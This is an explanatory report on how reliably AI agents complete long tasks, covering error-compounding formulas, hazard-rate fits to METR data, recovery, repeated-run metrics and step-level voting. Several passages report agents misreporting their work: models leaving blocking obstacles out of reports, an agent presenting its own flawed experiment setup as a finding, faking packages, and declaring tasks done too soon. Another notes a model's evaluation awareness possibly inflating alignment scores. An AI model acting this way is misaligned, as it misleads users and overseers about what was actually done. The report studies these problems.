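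A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and for some work they are not. METR found little sign of this relationship in questions about videos, and the prices of freelance coding jobs did not predict their difficulty either. On the Remote Labor Index, too, how long a project took a person did not predict whether an agent would fail at it. A twenty-hour data project may be easier for an agent than a two-hour logo. The gap between agents' performance on freelance work and on software therefore cannot be measured in hours.

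By late 2026 the best model for software was no longer always the best overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although the researchers judged it bad at software engineering.

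This counts against a simple version of (Transfer), in which whatever improves a model at software improves it equally at everything else. But it is compatible with a weaker version, in which practice on software helped all of these models up to some level and other training now separates them. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable and left out government and real estate, so their ranking is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

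The gap between coding and other work has narrowed unevenly. On short tasks, agents' ability to operate business software has largely caught up with their coding. The share of freelance projects they complete successfully rose from almost zero to about two in five within 13 months. Epoch's staff still find the models weaker at judgment than at code.

### The finished product and the process

Better scores would not answer an objection that Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI at work, raised in June 2026. He argued that these tools treat the final product as the record of the work, while much knowledge work depends on the process.

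The difference matters less to a programmer, because a finished repository contains the code, the tests and usually the history of changes, and a colleague can run the program to see what it does. A recommendation to buy chairs from a certain supplier may not explain why the company turned down a cheaper one, which somebody may need to know next year. A manager who had compared the suppliers personally would also have learned things about the market that the recommendation leaves out. The agent's trajectory lists every command, but few managers would read it, and it may not contain the reasons.

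David Manheim, who works on AI policy, replied that training targets are the cause. If the design of the tools is at fault, developers can change the harness, for instance by having the agent log each option it rejects and why. If Manheim is right, a model may fill in such a log carelessly until developers reward good logs during training.

Much of the training companies have described fits Manheim's explanation, because it rewards the files an agent leaves behind. But rewarding those files can also improve how the agent works. Surge's office training, for example, led its model to run tests more often. A model can learn a habit this way if the habit leads to better files, but it gets no reward for notes that would only help a colleague a year later.

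The Odoo trial, which predates this exchange, shows the problem Mollick had in mind. As the scenarios grew harder, the agent failed to document its more complex decisions, the ones people are most likely to question. Either diagnosis fits, since the harness didn't enforce good records and the models' training may not have rewarded them.

Evidence since June is indirect. In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have believed it, because the mistake was in how Astra had set up the experiment.

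Mollick's own experience since then has been more mixed. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of suggestions for a set of charts and getting back what would have been hours of work. Because each version took so little effort, Mollick asked for many, picked some, and reacted to others with comments as vague as "make it better". The agent also found that Mollick had counted the months wrong. For charts in a blog post, choosing between finished versions seems to be enough involvement in the process.

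Fable did less well on a larger project. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) had the model recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick's checks, some of them with other AI systems, found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them itself, and a teacher who saw only the finished site couldn't tell that they had occurred. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or the original instructions.

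## How errors add up over many steps: the mathematics

Failing to notice mistakes, as Fable did with the literature course, matters more in longer tasks because there are more chances to go wrong. Simple formulas give the size of this effect if their assumptions hold.

### Getting every step right

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step spoils the result. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ.

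| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a slightly less than even chance of completing a 69-step task. The chance of success drops to half after about 0.69/e steps, where e is the chance of an error at each step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a single step, but an agent that would almost certainly fail a 500-step task at 99% would succeed more often than not at 99.9%. To complete 90% of 500-step tasks, an agent could make only about one error in every 4,700 steps.

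### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that ordinary language models are "doomed". These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. On his slide, he called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

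LeCun was more careful in an interview the same month, calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman asks whether the truth in the training data might pull a model back towards correct answers. LeCun replies that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but not on the enormous range of unusual ones. His worry is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a model can correct its earlier mistakes, and the formula assumes that it can't. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun was still making the argument in September 2025.

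In the post *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions: that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. A verifier such as the proof assistant Lean can reject a bad step, and the model can then try again. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between models with a verifier and models without one. He proposes testing this against data but reports no results.

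The formula is also very sensitive to e when n counts tokens. If one token in 10,000 caused an irreparable error, an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Coding agents do finish jobs of that length, so irreparable errors must be much rarer. Most tokens can't do much harm. A badly worded comment doesn't break the program, and if the agent mistypes a command, the shell usually returns an error.

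### Adding recovery

To allow for recovery, suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, and that the agent repairs the error with probability r before it spoils the result. A step then does lasting damage with probability e(1 − r), and the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If 2% of steps go wrong, the results are as follows:

| Share of errors repaired (r) | Success on 100 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
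|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 34 steps |
| 0.3 | 24% | 49 steps |
| 0.9 | 82% | 346 steps |

The agent makes about two mistakes per 100 steps in every row. Repairing 90% of them instead of 30% lets it work about seven times as long before its chance of success falls to half.

The same model could therefore be dependable on well-tested software and undependable elsewhere, because an agent can repair only the errors it notices. Suppose it can fix 95% of the errors it notices in any kind of work. On well-tested software, failed tests and error messages might reveal 95% of its errors, so r is about 0.9 and it completes 82% of 100-step tasks. When it handles someone's email and bills, it might notice only 30% of its errors, so r is a little under 0.3 and it completes about 24%. These percentages are invented, but the difference in feedback is real, as the Odoo trial showed.

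The formula also limits what (Transfer) could achieve. If further training on software made the agent perfect at repairing the errors it notices, and this skill carried over completely to other work, its success on tested software would rise from 82% to 90%. Its success with email and bills would still be about 24%, because it would still miss 70% of its errors there. It would gain much more from something that exposed those errors, such as the closing balances in the bank-statement example, or from a habit of looking for evidence that it is wrong.

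Agents do recover from some errors outside software. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents on desktop and web tasks recovered from a substantial share of their errors without help. Recovery typically took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the longest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. The formula does not count these extra steps, each of which is another chance for the agent to make an error.

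Agents sometimes have evidence of an error and don't act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. A run in which the agents repaired every error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so these results don't show that r is zero.

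Judging by the same records, saved copies are only a partial remedy. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Ord's half-life

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's data on software and research tasks, measuring length in human working time instead of steps. Ord borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that no failure has happened yet. If it is constant, an agent's success halves with each added time horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. An agent with a 50% time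 horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

(1/2)^(t/h).

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would therefore have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting it equal to 0.8 and solving for t gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. For 99%, t is about 0.0145h. An agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 2 hours 35 minutes at 80% and 7 minutes at 99%.

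METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for a 50% success rate and 15 minutes for 80%. A constant hazard predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the fit is weak evidence of poor recovery, because the recovery formula also produces a constant hazard. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors has a success curve of the same shape as one that repairs none, but its half-life is about ten times as long.

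People's results did not fit a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so at a constant hazard rate they would have completed about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of each time it grows by 1.5 hours.) People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but the data also mix people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

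In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after seeing a new analysis that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

(1/2)^((t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR itself fits a third curve, the log-logistic, in which success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). All three can agree about the 50% horizon and still differ greatly elsewhere. For an agent with an eight-hour horizon, they give:

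| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min | 2 h |
| 99% horizon | 7 min | 25 seconds | 5 min |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 25% | 35% | 33% |

METR's data can't show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right. In the fits Ord discusses, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the log-logistic curve's, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

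The log-logistic curve has a plausible explanation too. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum reply to Ord, suggests that a longer task is also more likely to contain one exceptionally hard subtask. In its model, a task is assigned one random number for each unit of its length, an agent is assigned more numbers the more capable it is, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number. If the agent has m numbers and the task has t, the agent's chance of success is m/(m + t). This is the log-logistic curve with β = 1, and the values of β fitted to AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. The post acknowledges that agents also fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that the constant hazard was only a first approximation.

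The hazard can also appear to fall with task length even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every hour of length on half of all tasks, and with every ten hours on the other half. Average success then falls by 28% over the first hour of length but by only 7% from ten hours to eleven, because almost all the ten-hour tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

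### When steps are not alike or independent

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from the API tools company Postman, tested the pⁿ formula fairly directly. It gave 19 models small jobs, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading, first separately and then in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the separate jobs. Multiplying the pass rates of the jobs in each 20-job chain predicts that about 41% of the chains would succeed, but 74% did, excluding chains that no model passed.

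Part of the gap comes from the grading. When jobs are run separately, the grader checks each job's answer field by field, but a chain has only one final answer. Multiplying 20 pass rates therefore counts the risk of a badly delivered answer 20 times. That risk was large, since in 77% of the failed chains the agent did the work correctly and erred only in delivering the answer. Many of the early jobs were also unnecessary for the last one, and a typical successful run took only 14 calls. The result is good evidence against multiplying benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that agents recover well from errors.

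Real tasks also contain many steps that hardly matter. An agent that lists the wrong folder can list another, but one that sends a payment to the wrong person may not get the money back. Suppose that 95 of 100 steps are harmless and that a mistake at any of the other five ruins the task. With a 2% error rate at each step, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with about 13% if a mistake at any of the 100 steps ruined the task. The risk from a personal agent may therefore depend more on how many times it sends, pays or deletes something than on the total number of steps.

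Errors can also cluster, because one misunderstanding may cause many of them. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 20 and then gets a fifth of its steps wrong, but makes no errors on the other 19. Its average error rate is 1% per step, so the pⁿ formula predicts 37% success on 100-step tasks. The true figure is 95%, because all the errors fall in the tasks it misunderstands. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, in chains of agents, if errors tend to occur together, the chance of having none is at least as high as the formula for independent errors predicts. But clustering can also make a second attempt less likely to catch the mistake, as the repeated errors in *MortarBench* showed.

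Early errors that corrupt later steps have the opposite effect. They make no difference in the pⁿ formula, which assumes that a single wrong step ruins the task, but they matter when recovery is possible, because an error becomes harder to repair once other work depends on it. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible only after another two thirds of the run.

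In one reported case, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It could have corrected the message in one step if it had checked the recipient at once. Because it believed it had asked the right person, waiting seemed sensible on every later turn.

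### Repeated runs and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is inconsistent on every task or consistently passes some and fails others. To measure the difference, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability q, all k succeed with probability q^k.

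An erratic agent and a steady agent can both solve 80% of tasks on average. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, while the steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| All of eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of eight succeeds | over 99.9% | 80% |

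The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The steady agent's pass^8 is 80%, because it always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Any other agent that averages 80% has a pass^8 between these two values.

Which agent is better depends on whether anything can check the work. With good automatic tests and a sandbox, a programmer could run the erratic agent eight times and keep a version that passes, which would solve nearly every task. A user can't send eight versions of an email and keep the best one, so the steady agent is more useful for that kind of work, provided that the user can find out which tasks it handles. Pass^k doesn't measure success over a run of different tasks. Both agents have the same 17% chance of completing eight tasks chosen at random.

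Researchers can't observe q directly, so they estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the 10 runs form 45 pairs, and both runs succeeded in 28 of them. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average because chance variation in the observed rate inflates the square. In general, the estimate for c successes in n runs is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

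Real agents fall between the two extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. The second figure would have been 2% if every task had the same independent chance of success on each attempt, and 61% if the agent always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a similar pattern in METR's data. When an AI model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on the task's length and independent chance.

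Repeated runs can also be used to test whether the hazard really falls during a task. If it is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require getting through two hours at the same risk. This holds even if some tasks are much harder than others, provided long tasks have the same mix of hazard rates as short ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses this test to distinguish a changing hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and proves that a success curve alone can't distinguish them.

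For the five strongest models in METR's older data, double successes were more common than a constant or falling hazard would allow. That suggests a rising hazard, the opposite of Ord's revised view. But the result depends on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's newer data it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. Even if the result is sound, it could mean either that errors build up as an agent works or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI. To tell which, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

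## Measurements of reliability on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that repeats one easy step many times. Because every step is equally hard, the task can show whether errors build up as a model works. They wanted to measure execution, meaning how well a model carries out a plan, without also testing whether it can make one.

### Adding up a list of numbers

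The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task tests only execution, because the model gets the plan from the words and the knowledge from the dictionary.

Suppose "chair" is worth −40, "river" 62 and "apple" 17. Given the words in that order, the model should report running totals of −40, 22 and 39. If it reports −40, 32 and 49, it has failed the task, but only the second turn counts as wrong, because 32 plus 17 is 49. Scoring each turn separately shows whether the error rate changes during the task.

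The researchers first tested two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have reached that point at turn 69. Larger models stayed above 50% for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

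Models had trouble keeping a running total. Over long runs, they could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly, but they slowly got worse when they had to add each new number to their own total, and worse still when they also had to look the number up. A coding agent would avoid this problem by writing a short script. But it also has to keep track of things like which of 25 customers it has already written to, and a list in a file is probably safer for that than the model's own tracking.

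### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, either because the prompt was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong.

Both causes mattered. When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. But even these models did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total.

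For these models, then, errors are not independent. An early slip makes later slips likelier, even when the later steps are no harder.

The researchers also looked for this pattern in annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on an online shopping benchmark and 48% in a household game. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because an agent that misunderstands its task at the start will also repeat its mistakes, and these runs had no corrected history for comparison.

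### What reasoning changed

Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step did not remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the protection may come from the harness, which removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. If the second explanation is right, some of the protection depends on the harness, and a developer could lose it by changing what stays in the prompt.

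Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. The researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list whose values it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even large models managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made roughly one error per 10,000 additions.

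All these models are from 2025, so the step counts are out of date. Self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for current agents, which usually reason before they act. But the experiment tested this on only one family of reasoning models, with a task in which the right next step was always clear. An agent that wrongly concludes the damaged stock is in a fridge could reason carefully and still build on that error.

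### Forgetting the right things

Hiding a model's earlier turns can protect it from its old mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This also saves tokens. But it works only because the model needs just the latest total to continue.

In most work, an agent can safely forget some of its history but not all of it. An agent going through a folder of bank statements can forget a script that failed, but it needs to remember that the user's first message said payments to Sam are rent. Codex and Claude Code both shorten a long history automatically, and the agent keeps that remark only if the summary includes it.

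The annotated runs include failures of this kind. In one, an agent in the household game left important details out of its notes, such as which objects it had visited and what it had found there, and its later notes had the same gaps. In another, a shopping agent got stuck in a loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, without getting closer to what the user wanted. These are individual cases and don't show how often current agents lose instructions or drift from their goals.

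### Software that was almost finished

In Surge AI's coding study, Mehta and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE before training the model. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 requests for new features in real software projects, with reference solutions that add an average of 668 lines. The model failed 83 of the requests, but the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In 84% of the failed runs, the model broke nothing that had worked before.

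The researchers then compared the original and trained models' runs on tasks that only the trained model solved. Four kinds of failure recurred in the original model's runs.

The first was a lost requirement. One request listed 20 requirements, and the eighteenth asked for two functions to belong to a particular object. The model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere in the file. Its code passed 121 of 137 tests, and the other 16 all failed because the functions were not on that object.

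The model also tested too narrowly. In one task, a change had to work for both named and unnamed functions, but the model handled only unnamed ones and wrote all its tests for those. In another task, it deleted two components of a website to stop the page from shifting as it loaded, which broke something that was supposed to stay the same. In its final review, the model judged the deletion harmless.

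The fourth failure was an unchecked assumption. The model had to write a solver for a two-dimensional physics problem without a reference solution to compare it with. It assumed the problem was effectively one-dimensional, wrote a one-dimensional solver, and checked it against data based on the same assumption. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as a test. The test exposed a fault before the model submitted its work.

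These cases don't show how common each failure is, because the researchers chose them from tasks on which training had helped. A high share of passed tests can also make a job seem closer to finished than it is. A colleague can easily move two functions, but if an agent gets one of a family's seven holiday bookings wrong, the family may have nowhere to sleep for a night.

Training on 1,700 programming tasks raised the model's DeepSWE score from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large projects such as reproducing a whole software library, the number of successes rose from one to five. This second gain is uncertain because the set is so small and each model attempted each task only once. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 42. The gain would be important if it held up, because none of the training tasks were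 as long as these projects.

The evidence for improvement across all the study's benchmarks is much stronger. If training had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than one time in a thousand. The researchers work for Surge, which built the training tasks and has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

### How precise the figures are

Small differences between scores on long tasks often mean little. When Mehta and colleagues ran the original model on DeepSWE, it solved 30 of the 113 tasks. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the same model, in the same harness, with a score equivalent to solving 35. Chance or small differences in the setup could explain this five-task gap, which is larger than the whole gain on SWE-Marathon.

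METR's time horizons are also least certain for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a skilled person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured how long people took on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The update lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated 50% horizon. If the estimate were five hours, the true horizon could still plausibly be more than eleven.

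The stronger a model is, the more its 50% horizon depends on those few long tasks, because it solves nearly all the short ones. The 80% horizon falls at shorter task lengths and should be less affected, though it still depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR also acknowledges that it has limited capacity and may measure a model some time after release or not at all. Its horizons are therefore more useful for following the general trend than for deciding whether to trust a new model with a particular eight-hour job.

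### Obstacles left out of the report

Unfinished work does less harm if the agent says what is missing. Suppose an agent preparing a spreadsheet for a tax return can't open September's bank statement. A user who knows this can download the statement again in a minute, but one who is told only that the spreadsheet is ready may file the return with a month missing.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

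The agent had encountered the obstacles that it left out of its reports, whereas in most of the silent failures in business software it didn't know that it had broken a rule. The omissions are easier to reduce, since the agent needs no new information to write an honest report. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce them. A few lines of instructions are easy to add and don't require a verifier, but people who use the same models in another harness won't necessarily get them. The instructions also can't reveal problems that the agent hasn't noticed.

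Instructions alone may also be too weak elsewhere. In Matter's experiments, a rule against faking packages didn't reliably stop agents from doing it.

The test results may also be too favourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and argues that similar scores on the alignment tests therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The worry is reasonable, because a model that suspects it is being tested may report more fully than it would in ordinary use. The scores alone can't confirm it, though.

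*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers saw the models loop unproductively or declare tasks complete too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, but accepts that it has more to do. The complaints are not measurements and don't show that the new models fail in these ways more often than the old ones.

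### Checks along the way

Sinha and colleagues tried to reduce accumulating errors in the running-sum task by telling models to check their previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. The results were mixed. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

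Training seems to work better. After Surge's training, the model checked its work more thoroughly but needed fewer steps. Its median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Good checks can therefore save steps, presumably by catching mistakes before the agent builds on them. The training required 1,700 expert-written tasks and a run on 64 high-end processors.

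The evidence an agent checks its work against probably matters more than how often it checks. Recalculating a sum repeats the method that may have gone wrong. Surge's trained model often looked for separate evidence instead. When it had to write a decompressor and had no compressed files to test it on, it wrote a compressor first, then confirmed that it could recover the original files. This check could still miss a misunderstanding of the file format, because if both programs shared the error, the files would still come back intact.

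An agent doing personal work can sometimes find separate evidence too, such as the bank's closing balances, but for many decisions it has no such evidence. Surge's method also needs a verifier during training, though the trained model can work without one. To teach an agent to handle email this way, a company would need practice tasks whose results it could check.

### A million steps without an error

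The largest improvement comes from splitting work into tiny pieces and voting on each one. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models' success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

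The researchers' system, MAKER, makes each move as follows:

1. It gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model sees nothing else of the history.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to be wrong.
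4. It collects answers until one has three more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

Suppose that a single answer is right with probability p and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then gains a lead of k votes first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

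| Accuracy of one answer | Lead required | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 (no real vote) | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 99% |
| 90% | 8 | 98% |

A few extra votes make a very large difference, and the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At 99.9% accuracy, a puzzle with 30 disks needs a lead of only four votes, though it has about a thousand times as many moves as one with 20 disks.

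MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. It needed three or more answers per move, which took over three million calls to the model. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered, so the method is affordable mainly because each step is easy enough for a cheap model.

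The steps have to be small because votes count only if the answers match exactly. A model that is right 99% of the time on one move has about a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 moves in a row right. By the researchers' formulas, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost roughly 17,000 times as much as voting on single moves. Running a whole job several times and comparing the results is therefore a poor substitute for checking each step.

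In the running-sum experiments, Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among several answers at each turn, but this improved Gemma3-12B only slightly. Voting probably worked better in MAKER because every call starts with a correct position and no old mistakes, whereas all the votes on a running sum came from the same growing history, which could push them towards the same error. Voting also can't help if the right answer is rarer than a wrong one, and without reasoning the running-sum models could hardly add two numbers in a single turn.

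The model's errors in the puzzle were mostly random. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But over the full puzzle, a few positions caused repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these repeated errors considerably. When the researchers repaired badly formatted answers instead, more moves started with two wrong votes.

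Voting is much less promising for misunderstandings, which a model tends to repeat. Suppose a model files the $900 payment to a flatmate correctly in 40% of its answers and as a gift in the other 60%. If a category needs a lead of three votes to win, the correct one would win only 23% of the time, so voting would make the result worse. The repeated errors in *MortarBench* suggest that many mistakes with bank statements are misunderstandings of this kind.

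The puzzle was also unusually suitable in other ways. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined each step in advance, but an agent planning a trip has to work out the steps itself. Two good emails will rarely match word for word, though the researchers suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A coding agent could also solve the Towers of Hanoi with a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues accept this but say they chose the puzzle to test reliable execution.

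Voting could still help a personal agent with small, exact decisions. It might catch a mistyped amount or an address copied from the wrong row before the agent sends anything. It doesn't need a separate verifier, but the model has to give the correct answer more often than any other.

### Saved states and human review

MAKER passes the complete position from one call to the next, so every move leaves a saved state the system could resume from. Few real tasks have a state that fits on one line, as MAKER's does. Copies of files or whole machines are easy to save, but a copy is useful only if something shows that the agent should go back to it. Even then, going back would have been enough in little more than a third of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

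Human review doesn't need an automatic verifier, because the reviewer does the checking. Its main drawback is the time it takes. A business owner who spends a minute on each of 25 payment reminders needs 25 minutes, which may be well worth it before messages go to customers. Checking every step by which the agent found the unpaid invoices would take much longer and could cancel out the benefit of using an agent. It therefore makes sense to review the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages, and let the agent do the rest without review.

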